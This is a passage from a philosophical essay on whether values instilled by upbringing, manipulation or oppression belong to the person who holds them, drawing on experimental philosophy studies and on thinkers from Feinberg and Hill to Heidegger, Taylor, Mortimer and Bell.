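The statistical result shows that the two sets of answers are correlated, but not which comes first. Someone who has already decided to excuse Bill might then say that the killing did not reflect his real self. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, mentions critics who think Sripada's use of such statistical modelling is flawed. Cova instead looked for a new prediction. Other research had found that people readily believe that others are good deep down and are reluctant to believe that anyone is thoroughly bad. If manipulation makes people doubt that an action came from someone's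 real self, it should therefore affect their judgement of bad actions more than of good ones.

Cova tested this on 391 people, some of whom read that Dr Z had raised Bill to save Mrs White. On a scale from −3 to 3, Bill's average responsibility for killing her was 2.61 when Dr Z had not raised him and 1.29 when Dr Z had. For saving her, the averages were 1.44 and 1.31. Cova also asked whether the action came from Bill's own desires and the kind of person he truly was, which is close to asking whether the values behind it were his own. For killing her, 74 per cent of the combined scores were positive when Dr Z had not raised him and 47 per cent when Dr Z had. For saving her, the figures were 91 and 65 per cent.

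Another of Cova's studies, with 532 people, was based on Mele's zygote argument. A goddess creates Bill's zygote knowing for certain that on his thirtieth birthday he will kill his aunt for her money or, in another version, give his inheritance to found a homeless shelter. Across both versions, 88 per cent of the responsibility scores were positive. Bill's average score for the killing was 1.90, compared with 2.73 when the goddess had no part in creating him. When she created him but gave the killing only a 95 per cent chance, the average was 2.23, not significantly different from 1.90. This suggests that people were reacting at least partly to her involvement, not only to determinism. Her involvement did not significantly change how responsible people thought Bill was for founding the shelter.

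So most people do not share the intuition that the zygote argument starts from. But Cova's story stated that Bill acted on his deeply held values, which may have encouraged readers to treat those values as his own. Cova also admits that one result does not fit his explanation. In the shelter story, the goddess's involvement made people less inclined to trace the gift to Bill's real self, but they held him no less responsible for it.

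Murray and Lombrozo ran seven experiments and found that manipulation lowers judgements of responsibility most when it bypasses what the manipulated person thinks and wants. A normal upbringing works by changing what a child thinks and wants, so their finding gives little reason to expect people to treat upbringing and manipulation alike. Such studies cannot settle whether Bill's values are really his own, but they suggest that people mainly want to know what Dr Z's methods did to his mind.

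### Education and indoctrination

All early education bypasses a child's reason to some extent, so we cannot distinguish it from indoctrination on that basis alone. A two-year-old learns not to bite long before she can follow an argument against biting. Abdullayeva calls this a paradox of educating for autonomy, adapting an idea from the British philosopher R. S. Peters, who wrote that a child must enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Adults want the child to think for herself and live by her own values, but they have to begin with other people's ideas and with habits she did not reason her way into.

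Peters's solution depends on the kind of habit a child is taught. A habit can be blind, as when someone follows a rule only because of drilling, or it can leave room for intelligence. Abdullayeva's example of the second kind is taking off one's shoes at the door. A person may do this automatically and still know that it keeps the floor clean, so she can make an exception when the house is on fire. Teaching a child habits of this kind prepares her to think about them.

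Abdullayeva objects that an intelligent habit may still not be the child's own, because someone could be very flexible in serving a purpose that other people gave her. Dr Z, for example, might well have preferred a resourceful Bill to one who merely obeyed. The objection seems right, so a test of method is not enough.

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg describes rights that adults hold in trust for a child until she can use them. Cutting off a baby's legs would violate her right to walk down the street, even though she cannot walk yet. Parents can similarly close off choices before a child is old enough to make them. Feinberg thinks they should send her into adult life with as many open opportunities as possible.

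One of Feinberg's examples is the schooling of Amish children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, although state law required attendance until sixteen. The Court thought two more years would do little to prepare them for Amish life. Feinberg worries that an education suited to only one way of life shuts a child out of the others. A boy who leaves school at fourteen may become an excellent farmer, but he will struggle to become an engineer if he later wants to.

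In "The Child's Right to an Open Future?" (2003), a response to Feinberg, Claudia Mills argues that keeping every option open for a child is neither possible nor desirable. A concert violinist usually has to start as a small child, and her practice takes time she could have spent learning gymnastics or Chinese. But a child whose parents give her a few weeks of everything never finds out what it is like to belong to a tradition. Ruth could understand the value of patience as well as she did only because she had spent years with people who practised it.

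Most of this difficulty disappears if the child needs only the ability to examine and change what she has received, not every opportunity. Abdullayeva builds her own solution to the paradox on Feinberg's right. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers take a related approach in *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008), which distinguishes two stages of moral agency. In childhood, the values that adults instil are authentic as long as they do not prevent the child from later being responsible for what she does. Once she has a developed set of values and can assess them, any further change has to respect that ability. A mother may therefore train a toddler to share without the child's consent, but she may not have the same trait implanted in her adult daughter.

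These tests assess a child's upbringing by its effect on what she can do later, so they do not require abilities she does not have yet. They also explain why early indoctrination can be worse than ordinary training even though both bypass reason. But a person may need less to be responsible for his actions than to govern his own life. A man whose parents taught him never to question his family's feud could be fully responsible for attacking a neighbour and still have had little chance to decide whether the feud was worth continuing.

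Judging an upbringing is also different from judging the person it produced. Suppose a cult does everything it can to stop a girl from asking questions, but she asks them anyway because she is stubborn and lives near a public library. At thirty she has rejected most of what it taught her but kept its habit of sharing meals with strangers. The cult treated her badly, and if it had succeeded, she could not have examined this habit. Since it failed, its methods give her no reason to think the habit is not her own.

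Ruth in variant B does well on a forward-looking test because the people who raised her left her able to compare her life with others, whether or not they meant to. In variant D the elders told her false stories, but not every untruth that adults tell children fails the test. Many parents tell their children that Santa Claus exists, and most of the children find out the truth without much trouble. It would be worse if the elders had kept up the stories when Ruth asked at twelve whether they were true, or had punished her for asking. We also need to know what else they taught her. If Ruth would recoil on discovering the deceit, it is because she thinks people should not lie to those who trust them, which she probably also learned from the elders.

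## Oppressive upbringing: values that harm the person who holds them

Ruth's elders could have wronged her even if every story they told her was true. Suppose that her brothers learned trades while she carried trays, and the adults told her this was because a woman's time matters less than a man's. They let her ask questions, and she came to agree with them. Some philosophers would doubt that her devotion is her own, because the lesson she learned was that she matters less. Others would ask whether learning it damaged her ability to judge it.

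### The deferential wife

In "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), the American philosopher Thomas Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and makes love whenever he is in the mood. He does not defer to her about other things in return. She tends not to form interests, values or ideals of her own, and she is glad and proud to serve him.

Hill used the deferential wife as an example of servility and thought she failed to understand or take seriously her own moral rights. Knutzen (2020) reports in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* that later writers disagree about whether she governs herself. Gerald Dworkin thinks she can be autonomous, since she freely chooses to serve. Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund think her subservience is itself a defect in her autonomy.

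*‘A Life of Our Own’* describes Michael Garnett's version of the case, in which the deferential wife would choose the same life whatever her options were. Blaming her husband does not help here, because he may neither demand her deference nor believe in it, and she would still have the same values if he left.

### Views that set content aside

The views of Dworkin, Frankfurt and Christman are content-neutral, meaning that they allow a person to govern herself by any values, provided she is related to them in the right way. A country can govern itself by foolish laws, and it seems that a person can too. Monks and soldiers give up much of their independence, but Dworkin thinks that wanting to live under orders does not by itself make anyone less autonomous. If only good values could be a person's own, people who are badly wrong about how to live would have no values of their own.

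In *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Killmister tests several theories on two invented women, Julie and Meredith. Each has recently begun a relationship with a much older man, who says one morning that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. After thinking it over, Julie leaves him and Meredith decides to have implants. Killmister assumes most people will regard Julie as autonomous and have at least some doubts about Meredith. She does not treat these reactions as proof, but she wants a theory that could justify or correct them.

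Christman's alienation test gives the expected result for Julie. Meredith might feel alienated from her wish if she learned that it came from patriarchal ideas of beauty. But critics object, much as Weimer does about Beth, that a thorough upbringing would also have taught her to approve of those ideas.

Killmister thinks this complaint fails. If Meredith has absorbed only some oppressive norms, she can assess them by her other values. If all her values came from indoctrination, either they now make up her self, or she has a truer self that existed before anyone taught her anything. Most of Christman's critics reject the idea of such a self. Killmister still thinks Christman's test is incomplete, because it excludes manipulation without explaining what counts as manipulation.

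Mele's broader condition may rule out Julie's autonomy. Suppose her parents took great care to teach her, before she could assess the idea, that a woman's worth does not depend on her looks, and she cannot now give up this conviction. Killmister reads *Autonomous Agents* as counting a capacity as bypassed even if it has not yet developed. Mele makes an exception for values that a person's other values support, as long as those other values were not compelled in the same way. Julie finds her conviction reasonable, but she also learned to respect reasons and evidence as a small child, and she cannot shed that respect either. On this reading, Mele would have to say that she is not autonomous, even though her parents only taught her to think well of herself and to think clearly.

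### False norms

Natalie Stoljar argues in "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000) that the content of a value does matter. She draws on the sociologist Kristin Luker's interviews with women in California who had taken contraceptive risks and then sought abortions. Luker found that many had tacitly weighed the pros and cons. Using contraception meant admitting they planned to have sex, which respectable women were not supposed to do, while a pregnancy might prove they were fertile or persuade a man to commit.

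Stoljar thinks women like these could pass content-neutral tests, because they reasoned about what they wanted and acted on it. But some of them accepted the norm that pregnancy and motherhood make a woman worthier, and Stoljar says women who accept this "accept something false". She concludes that preferences based on such norms are not autonomous.

On Stoljar's view, Meredith would lack autonomy if she had the operation because she thought her worth depended on her figure. Stoljar does not condemn the operation itself, which Meredith might have for a different reason, such as wanting a part in a film. Killmister thinks this partly answers Diana Meyers, who complains that restrictive accounts of autonomy "promiscuously stigmatize women as victims".

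Killmister objects that Stoljar never explains how a false norm interferes with self-government. If autonomy just means freedom from oppressive norms, saying that oppressive norms destroy autonomy explains nothing. The view also implies that a man who believes he is worth more than his wife holds an arrogance that is not his own, since he accepts a falsehood too. This is odd, because we usually treat such arrogance as his. Stoljar could reply that the wife's belief is about her own inferiority, but would then need to explain why underrating oneself threatens ownership when overrating oneself does not.

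Killmister suggests that a false belief reduces a person's autonomy when it stops her from acting on what she cares about. If Sally drinks decaffeinated coffee because she thinks it is ordinary coffee, she has not done what she meant to do. If Meredith is committed to opposing patriarchal norms and does not see that her operation conforms to them, her mistake leads her to act against that commitment. But if she has no commitment to opposing those norms, or to justice in general, the same mistake may not reduce her autonomy. An upbringing that left her indifferent to justice would then do less damage in this respect than one that taught her to care about it.

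Killmister has a partial answer, because she treats autonomy as a matter of degree and measures it in several ways. One measure is whether Meredith would endorse her wish if she knew its history and what patriarchy tends to do to women who grow up under it. If that knowledge would change her mind, she is less autonomous. But a woman who has learned to think little of herself might know all this and still endorse the wish, because she believes she deserves no better.

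### Self-worth

In "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994), Paul Benson considers how a woman's low opinion of herself affects her agency. He adapts the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband secretly manipulates his wife's surroundings until she thinks she is going mad. In Benson's version, the husband is an honest doctor who follows the medicine of his time, which treats a woman's strong passions and lively imagination as signs of illness. She has good reason to believe him. She can still act on desires she approves of, but she no longer regards herself as fit to answer for what she does. Benson thinks she has lost some of her freedom, although her desires may fit together well.

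Killmister helps explain how this happens. A person who trusts neither her perceptions nor her reasoning cannot use what she knows when she decides. If Ruth had noticed that nursing was wearing her aunt out, but assumed that a girl's impressions were worthless, her observation could not have affected what she thought of the practice. This damage is more specific than holding a false norm. A woman may believe that wives should obey their husbands and still escape it, because she has no doubt that she can think for herself.

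Westlund distinguishes two such wives. One can defend what she does only by repeating her husband's reasons. The other, whom Westlund calls the Anti-Feminist, lives in the same way but can give reasons of her own. Westlund counts only the second as autonomous, because she thinks autonomy requires a readiness to answer challenges. If the Anti-Feminist merely cites the Bible and refuses to discuss it further, she is not autonomous either.

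Killmister objects that people often cannot give further reasons for the beliefs they hold most deeply. Julie might be able to say only that women should not mutilate their bodies, and repeat this when someone asks why. It would be strange if the depth of her conviction made her less autonomous.

Benson's later view avoids this problem, because he requires only that a person be willing to stand behind what she does. But that requirement seems too easy to meet. The hypnotist Albert Moll told a hypnotized man that after waking he should wrap a flowerpot in a cloth, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, and explained that the plant had looked cold and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. Benson adds conditions that rule out mind control. Killmister replies that these conditions seem to determine whether the action is the person's own, regardless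 of whether he stands behind it.

Self-trust therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for governing oneself. A person can also have too much confidence in values that a bad upbringing gave him.

### JoJo

Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator called Jo the First. As a boy, he goes everywhere with his father and learns to admire him. As an adult, he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. If he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, his answer is an emphatic yes.

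JoJo is wholehearted, so on Frankfurt's account his values are his own and he is responsible for acting on them. Wolf thinks it is doubtful at best that he is responsible, since it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She thinks he lacks sanity in her sense, because he cannot recognise and respond to what is true and good. She says the same, with qualifications, of slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists whose societies gave them mistaken values they could not help having. In her view, a man who could see that his values are bad but does not bother to look remains fully responsible, because bad values do not remove responsibility by themselves.

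Wolf's condition concerns responsibility, and she does not deny that JoJo's cruelty comes from his deepest self. Other philosophers apply similar conditions to autonomy. Knutzen, for example, thinks autonomy depends more on the capacity to find out what matters and pursue it than on authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one possible reason for such conditions. If the deferential wife wants to do what she has good reason to do, but is wrong about what that is, then in a sense she has not authorised what she is actually doing. But a man who gives his savings to a useless charity has made the same kind of mistake, and his generosity still seems to be his own.

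Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) argue in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* that Wolf has shown only that JoJo does not know cruelty is wrong, not that he could not find out. They had also noticed that students needed considerable coaching before agreeing that JoJo is not responsible, so they ran an experiment.

They wrote three versions of the story and gave each to 30 students at Bowling Green State University. The first described a cruel dictator and did not mention his childhood. In the second, he had JoJo's upbringing, in a country with no contact with the outside world. The third added that at 21 he spent a year in a developed country, saw leaders treat people with respect, and then went home and behaved just like his father. The students rated his blameworthiness from 1 to 7, and the averages were 5.8, 4.77 and 4.93 respectively.

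JoJo's upbringing reduced blame by about a point, but nobody thought he was blameless. The year abroad made no significant difference, which surprised Faraci and Shoemaker. They suggest that a year might be too short to dislodge such deep ignorance, but they also admit that the groups may have been too small to reveal an effect.

Faraci and Shoemaker (2014), in *Huck vs. JoJo*, tested a less exotic case, with 84 people reading each version. Tom, a racist, spits on a black man who has fallen in the street. Readers blamed Tom less if he had learned racism as a child on an isolated island (5.40 on average) than if he had learned to respect everyone and become a racist as an adult (6.68). Other groups read that Tom went against his beliefs and helped the man up. They praised Tom more if he had grown up on the island (5.40 against 4.28).

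Faraci and Shoemaker think people take into account how hard it was for Tom to see what he should do. They compare him to someone who has learned since childhood that the well-known duck-rabbit drawing shows only a duck. We would not be surprised if this person missed the rabbit, and would be impressed if they saw it. The comparison also suggests why we might especially admire a deferential wife the first time she says no.

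*Good Selves, True Selves* reports a rerun of the four Tom stories with 307 people, in which the upbringing again reduced blame. People also thought that the spitting expressed Tom's true self less if he had grown up on the island, and these ratings helped to account for the pattern of blame and praise. Asking about Tom's true self is closer to asking about ownership. But the other Tom had become a racist despite his upbringing, so people may have been responding to his decision as well as to what he knew. In a 2015 post for Oxford University Press, Shoemaker says that he and Faraci have got the same result about JoJo each time they have looked, but an independent replication would be better evidence.

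Researchers also disagree about why people assign less blame in these cases. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton explain in *Blame Mitigation* that some philosophers take such cases to support views like Wolf's, on which a bad upbringing impairs people's ability to see what is right. Recent experiments have led others to think that people are judging the agent's deep self. JoJo and Tom hurt other people, so we should not assume that the results apply to a woman whose values mainly hurt her.

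### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new preference adaptive, because the fox has unwittingly adjusted what it wants to what it can get. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible. A runner with a bad knee who teaches himself to enjoy swimming has not deceived himself about running, whereas the fox ends up thinking worse of the grapes.

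The fox once wanted the grapes. Ruth would resemble him if she had longed at twelve to learn carpentry, heard that girls could not, and then come to believe she had never really liked wood. But if she never thought of carpentry as something a girl might do, she gave up no earlier desire, and Elster's account fits her less well.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum writes about lifelong adjustments of this second kind. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who spent most of her working life carrying bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala. Only men could move on to better-paid work there. Jayamma did not protest and seems to have taken the arrangement for granted.

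Adjusting to limits is not always bad. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds are probably better off when they give up the wish, so we need a way to tell Jayamma's adjustment from theirs. Nussbaum uses a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, including good health, safety from violence and work on equal terms with others. She thinks governments owe people these opportunities even if the people have learned not to ask for them. Her argument shows that Jayamma's contentment is a poor reason for paying her less, even if her attitude was her own.

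### Whether denying ownership denies agency

In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), the Indian-born feminist philosopher Uma Narayan says that the Sufi Pirzada women of Old Delhi, who live in relative seclusion and wear the veil in public, bargain with patriarchy. They complain that veiling is uncomfortable and that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and social standing that go with these practices, and they know how their families would react if they stopped. Narayan thinks outsiders tend instead to picture women in traditional communities either as prisoners, on whom men impose every custom by force, or as dupes who cannot see how the customs harm them. Many women elsewhere do something similar to the Pirzada women when they shave their legs or wear make-up to work, and their decisions are still treated as their own.

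Narayan also fears how people may use the claim that such choices are not autonomous. A woman's objection to interference normally carries weight because the decision is hers. If officials may attribute her objection to her upbringing, they can overrule her while claiming that the decision was never her own. Narayan therefore sets a low standard for autonomy, under which a normal adult makes her own choices if she has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody is literally coercing her.

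Saba Mahmood's objection goes further, because even the idea of a bargain suggests that the women would prefer fewer restrictions. For *Politics of Piety* (2005), she spent two years in Cairo with women who met in mosques to study Islam and become more pious. An outspoken woman she calls Amal had worried that acting shy would be hypocritical when she did not feel it. Then she decided that she would have to create the virtue she lacked, and practised shy behaviour until it became part of her. Mahmood argues that people exercise agency when they live up to a norm, as Amal did, as well as when they resist one.

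Amal's efforts resemble those of Callard's music student, so they are good evidence that her shyness is her own work. But she took them up as an adult, so we can learn less from them about a woman who learned before she was five that she should keep quiet and has never had to make an effort to. Narayan's standard has a similar limit. The doctor's wife in Benson's example may meet it, since nobody is coercing her and nothing is wrong with her mind, but she has stopped trusting herself. We should be able to say that someone has lost trust in herself without giving anybody permission to run her life.

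Defenders of more demanding accounts can show that lower autonomy does not have to mean fewer rights. Killmister notes that respecting someone morally and protecting her from paternalism may call for different levels of autonomy. A woman could be unable to question her deference and still be entitled to decide whether to go home to her husband. Knutzen likewise argues that an account based on people's capacity to respond to genuine values need not have illiberal consequences. These replies do not remove Narayan's worry about how officials would use the idea of lower autonomy in practice.

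In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader criticises preferences that are incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and that we would expect her to change if her conditions improved and she could examine the preferences. A preference can meet all three conditions and still be the person's own, and Khader does not claim otherwise.

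Suppose a woman eats only after her husband and sons have finished, and is often hungry. She may believe she deserves less food, or she may have worked out that her sons will support her in old age only if she puts them first now. In the second case, telling her to respect herself would be useless, but a pension might help. Khader thinks people who want to help should find out from the woman which explanation is right, and include her in deciding what to change. *‘A Life of Our Own’* mentions Khader's discussion of an intervention in India, which she uses to argue that focusing on women's autonomy often fails.

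Khader still needs an account of flourishing, and people from different cultures may disagree about it. A helper who tells a woman "this is bad for you" can also be arrogant. But she can answer that claim by describing her life. If someone tells her instead that her values are not really hers, anything she says in reply may be treated as more evidence of her upbringing.

### Owning a harmful value

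A value can be a woman's own and still be bad for her. Suppose that at forty Ruth stops believing that her time matters less than her brothers'. She might go on nursing the old man but tell her brothers that they are now responsible for Tuesdays and Thursdays. Her devotion would then have survived without the belief. Or she might stop nursing altogether, because she now sees that she did it only because she thought she wasn't good enough to do anything else. She could then say that she had given up too much for the work, and that it had been wrong to bring her up for it. But she lived by that devotion and judged herself by it for decades, so it would be odd to tell her that it had never been her own.

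A value can also be Ruth's own without being her fault. While she still held the belief, she may have told an exhausted niece to stop complaining. The niece could reasonably resent this, since Ruth meant it. Yet we would blame Ruth less than a woman who had grown up with fairer views and abandoned them. JoJo's childhood may excuse him in the same way, though he has far more to excuse. Like Edgar, he may have no kinder self underneath, so his cruelty can still be his own.

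## Authenticity: whether living by unchosen values is being true to oneself

Even if Ruth's devotion is attributable to her, we may doubt that she is being true to herself when she lives by it. The answer depends largely on what the self is. Philosophers have described it as something a person finds, makes, or adopts from her surroundings, and even as something that partly consists of other people.

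### Sincerity and autonomy

People once valued being true to oneself mainly as a way of being true to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this older ideal sincerity. A sincere person tried to do what their position in society required, and did not try to appear other than they should. Ruth in variant A is sincere in this sense, since she does what her community expects of a daughter without pretending. Hegel called sincerity "the heroism of dumb service", because he thought people who absorb the customs around them without question end up subject to whoever has power.

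Authenticity is being true to oneself for its own sake. People often expect it to involve some conflict with custom, but such conflict is not enough to make someone authentic. Hegel discusses the title character of Diderot's *Rameau's Nephew*, who despises respectable society but still longs for a better place in it. He has stopped being sincere without yet having a life of his own.

Authenticity also differs from autonomy. Suppose a fisherman's son thinks hard about his prospects, trains as an accountant in the city and never regrets his reasoning. He governs his own life, yet he may feel for thirty years that it has little to do with who he is. Defenders of authenticity think some motives are so basic to a person that she would disintegrate as a person if she let her reasoning override them, and that she should sometimes follow them instead.

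### Finding a self

Rousseau thought that guidance for living should come from within, and that social life makes this hard by forcing people to play roles. On this model, nobody chooses the self she finds, so it cannot matter that a value is unchosen. The objection to Ruth's devotion is that other people taught it to her. If she was naturally tender before anyone taught her to care for the old, that tenderness would belong to her true self, but her belief that the young owe the old this care probably would not.

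Critics doubt that much would remain if we removed everything a person has learned from others, and Copp's doubts about values outside any society support this view. Freud and Nietzsche also made it harder to assume that whatever remained would be good.

In *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, Erler (2013) defends a more modest idea of the true self, which he connects with the person's life story. One of his examples is Penitent, a twenty-year-old gay man who sincerely shares his religious group's view that homosexuality is a perversion. After years of painful effort, Penitent no longer acts on his desires, and he marries a woman. They become close, though he is not sexually fulfilled. Erler thinks Penitent has gone against his true self, and would still find the choice disturbing if Penitent had grown up in a tolerant family and joined the group as an adult.

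If Penitent took in his religion as a child, he chose neither it nor his desires, so we can't decide which of the two he should be true to by asking which he chose. Erler expects liberals to agree with him about Penitent and conservatives to disagree, which suggests that both groups may be relying on their own values when they judge what his true self is.

### Making a self

The American philosopher David DeGrazia holds that people can create themselves authentically if they do so autonomously and honestly. As Erler explains the view, a person acts autonomously if she does what she prefers, identifies with that preference, and does not identify with it mainly because of influences that would alienate her if she reflected on them carefully. Honesty means presenting herself accurately, both to herself and to others. DeGrazia gives the example of an East Coast schoolboy who fails at this by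 putting on a southern accent to impress a girl from Louisiana.

Neither these conditions nor Christman's test of alienation requires that a person chose her values. Lack of choice counts against a value only under a stricter idea of self-making. Under one such idea, which Mortimer (2025) states in *Becoming authentic*, a person's authentic self is only the part of her that resulted from her own authentic control over what made her who she is. Mortimer then criticises what follows from this idea.

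Three invented parishioners show what this stricter idea implies. Helen grew up with atheist parents and became a Catholic at thirty, after two years of reading and arguing. Anna grew up Catholic, decided at eighteen that it was nonsense, and came back at thirty-five, after finding at her father's funeral that she still knew every response. Her brother Peter has gone to Mass every Sunday of his life and has never thought of stopping.

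On the strict version, Helen's faith looks authentic and Peter's does not. But Helen's parents taught her as a small child to follow an argument wherever it led, and that habit led her to the Church. She had no more control over acquiring it than Peter had over acquiring his religion. Anna is harder to classify because she decided to return but did not decide that the words would move her, and they move her partly because she learned them at five. If we count only what she controlled, we have to leave out her reason for deciding to return.

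DeGrazia's conditions work better here because applying them requires attention to the details of each case. If Helen would be dismayed to learn that she converted mainly because the priest flattered her, the authenticity of her new faith is in doubt, although she chose it. Erler describes a more extreme convert, who wholeheartedly obeys a sect's guru for ten years. Then his relatives get him away for two weeks and press him to think, and he concludes that the sect manipulated him. On DeGrazia's account, he was not acting authentically during those ten years. Anna may fail the honesty condition if she tells the parish that she never really stopped believing, while Peter could meet every condition.

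Anna might say instead that she has found out who she was all along. Remembering the words of the Mass is not enough to show this, since she probably also remembers the words of advertisements from that time. Her claim would be more believable if the Mass still mattered to her two years later, when her grief had eased, and if she could say what she now thought of her reasons for leaving.

### A paradox about getting started

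Mortimer argues that on a common picture of the self, nobody could ever become authentic:

1. A person has an authentic self only so far as she has authentically controlled what made her who she is.
2. She exercises control authentically only if what she does expresses an authentic self.
3. A small child's values come from her nature and upbringing, not from any such control.
4. She therefore starts without an authentic self, and can never take even a small step towards having one.

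This argument resembles Strawson's regress, but Strawson accepts his conclusion, while Mortimer thinks the argument must contain a mistake because some people plainly are authentic. Noggle, who counts a child's first self as authentic, would reject the first step. Heidegger's readers can reject it another way, by asking what a person does with her past instead of whether she controlled it.

### Taking over what one did not make

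Heidegger's word for authenticity, *Eigentlichkeit*, comes from *eigen*, which means "own", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests "ownedness" as a more literal translation. He thinks everyone is thrown into her situation, so he treats unchosen values as normal. A person owns what she does when she recognises it as part of the life she is leading and stands behind it. For example, a father may sit through a dull meeting with his son's teacher because that is what parents do, or because he cares about being a certain kind of father. In the second case he owns what he is doing, although he did not invent fatherhood or the practice of school meetings.

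Heidegger thinks people usually drift, and that it takes something like anxiety or an awareness of death to stop them. Suppose Ruth comes home from a funeral one night, looks at the row of trays for the morning, and cannot see the point of any of them. Although it would look the same to anyone watching, she might carry them the next day out of routine, or she might carry them knowing that she could stop, that she has only so many years, and that this is how she wants to use them.

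This gives Ruth little help in deciding which parts of her upbringing to take over, since a person can commit herself resolutely to almost anything. Critics have often connected this lack of guidance with Heidegger's joining the Nazi Party in 1933.

Charles Taylor puts more weight on the standards people share. In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), he argues that nobody can make something important just by deciding that it is. A man might be the only person with exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, but this would not make him an interesting individual unless the number meant something to other people too. Taylor thinks we learn from others the languages of expression that let us say who we are. He relies on shared questions of worth even when he defends originality, and writes that authenticity "is not the enemy of demands that emanate from beyond the self".

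Like his argument against radical choice, this shows that a person needs some standards she did not invent, but not that she has to keep the ones she grew up with. When Anna left the Church at eighteen, she may have relied on ideas about evidence that she shared with her friends at university. Shared standards can also be bad. The philosopher Mariana Ortega points out that people belong to communities with histories of bloodshed and racism, and inherit possibilities they should not repeat.

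### A self that includes other people

Mortimer blames his paradox on the assumption that the self is an individual, shaped by others but not made up of them. He goes further than Sandel and argues that other people are literally parts of a person's self. He draws on the Japanese philosopher Yasuo Deguchi, who describes the self as a "we". Even someone buying a sandwich leaves part of the action to the person behind the counter. Deguchi compares the "I" to the head of an organisation, who makes the final decision after the departments have done their work.

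A small child who copies her parents can then act authentically without first creating an authentic self, because she is expressing a self that includes them. Her relationships change as she becomes more capable, and Mortimer thinks an adult who still relied on her parents as a toddler does would no longer be expressing her self authentically.

Mortimer's main example is Hana, whose parents and community controlled her as she grew up. In one version of the story, she then marries into an abusive family. Years later she has a chance to leave, but she feels that her values are only what these people made of her, so she has nothing of her own to decide with. Mortimer suggests that she can begin by talking the decision over with her friend the case worker, whom she trusts. In doing so, she draws on a part of her self that the family has not spoiled.

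That is good advice, but it is unclear that Hana's friend must be part of her for it to work. Mortimer excludes her family from her authentic self because her bonds with them are too corrupt. The quality of the relationship then seems to decide the matter, and we could judge that without claiming that people contain one another. The girl raised from birth by a cult is also a difficulty, because she may trust and love the people who keep her from asking questions. On Mortimer's account, her early copying seems as authentic as any other child's. That may be acceptable if the question is whether the values are hers at six, but it gives her no protection at sixteen.

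### Gender norms

Some transgender people say that rules of masculinity or femininity express who they really are, though society produced these rules and many of the rules are harmful. *Being Your Best Self* (Bell, 2024) defends these claims. One example is the writer P. Carl, a trans man and a feminist with a doctorate in gender studies. In his autobiography, Carl describes chatting in a taxi with a man who complains about women and money. Carl hears himself agree, and afterwards tips the driver ten dollars for letting him indulge his "inner sexist jerk". He disapproves of this sort of masculinity but feels that it is part of him.

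Someone might explain such feelings as the result of training, as we might explain Ruth's. Bell replies that this explanation fails for many trans people, because nobody trained them to follow the norms that now feel like theirs, and their families often trained them to follow the opposite ones. The reply has some force, but children see a great deal of how both men and women are supposed to behave, and a girl can learn the rules for boys by watching her brothers.

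Bell rejects another possible explanation, that each person has an inborn masculine or feminine self that happens to match the rules, because the rules differ between cultures and depend on human practices. Drawing on Heidegger and Taylor, Bell proposes that authenticity is a project of building an intelligible self from the materials a society provides. The performer and writer Kate Bornstein compares living this way to making a collage, a new picture made from pieces somebody else printed.

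Bell holds that a person cannot own the facts about her history and psychology unless she sees them fairly clearly. This is an obstacle for Ruth in variant D, who cannot knowingly take over her upbringing while she believes the elders' stories. It is less of an obstacle in variant A, where she could learn most of what matters by thinking about it for an afternoon.

Bell also separates being authentic from being good. If dancing is authentic for someone and accountancy is not, she has a strong reason to dance, even if it would be imprudent. Similarly, a man can have an authentic reason to follow a norm of masculinity and a better, moral reason not to. A person can also own a set of norms without obeying all of them, or reject the set and keep one. For example, someone who rejects gender norms altogether may still wear suits because wearing them is part of who they are.

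In variant C, Ruth condemns the practice of nursing the old at home but still responds to the bell. Bell says that a norm that persistently moves a person is not authentic until she owns up to it, but also that disowning a norm can be inauthentic. So Ruth might be more honest about herself if she said, "I am someone who cares about this, and I think we should stop doing it to our daughters." Or she might find that she could never fit the devotion into a life she would call hers, in which case Bell would allow her to disown it.

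Bell assumes without argument that the feeling of authenticity responds to something real. That seems fair to people who have rarely been believed about their own lives. But Hill's deferential wife may feel just as strongly that serving her husband is who she is, so the feeling cannot be enough. Bell does establish that a value is not inauthentic merely because it comes from society, or even because it is bad.

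### What people count as someone's true self

Mortimer mentions experiments by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014), who found that people generally consider moral characteristics central to someone's identity. If so, most people would probably say that Ruth's devotion is closer to who she is than her taste in music, although she chose neither.

But what people count as someone's true self depends on what they approve of. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman and colleagues found that people's own moral views affected which behaviour they traced to a person's true self. Erler expected people to judge Penitent in much the same way. The finding is a reason to be cautious about our own reactions. A reader who admires Ruth's patience may find it obvious that she is being true to herself, while one who pities her may find it equally obvious that her true self is being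 suppressed.

### Commitment without exploration

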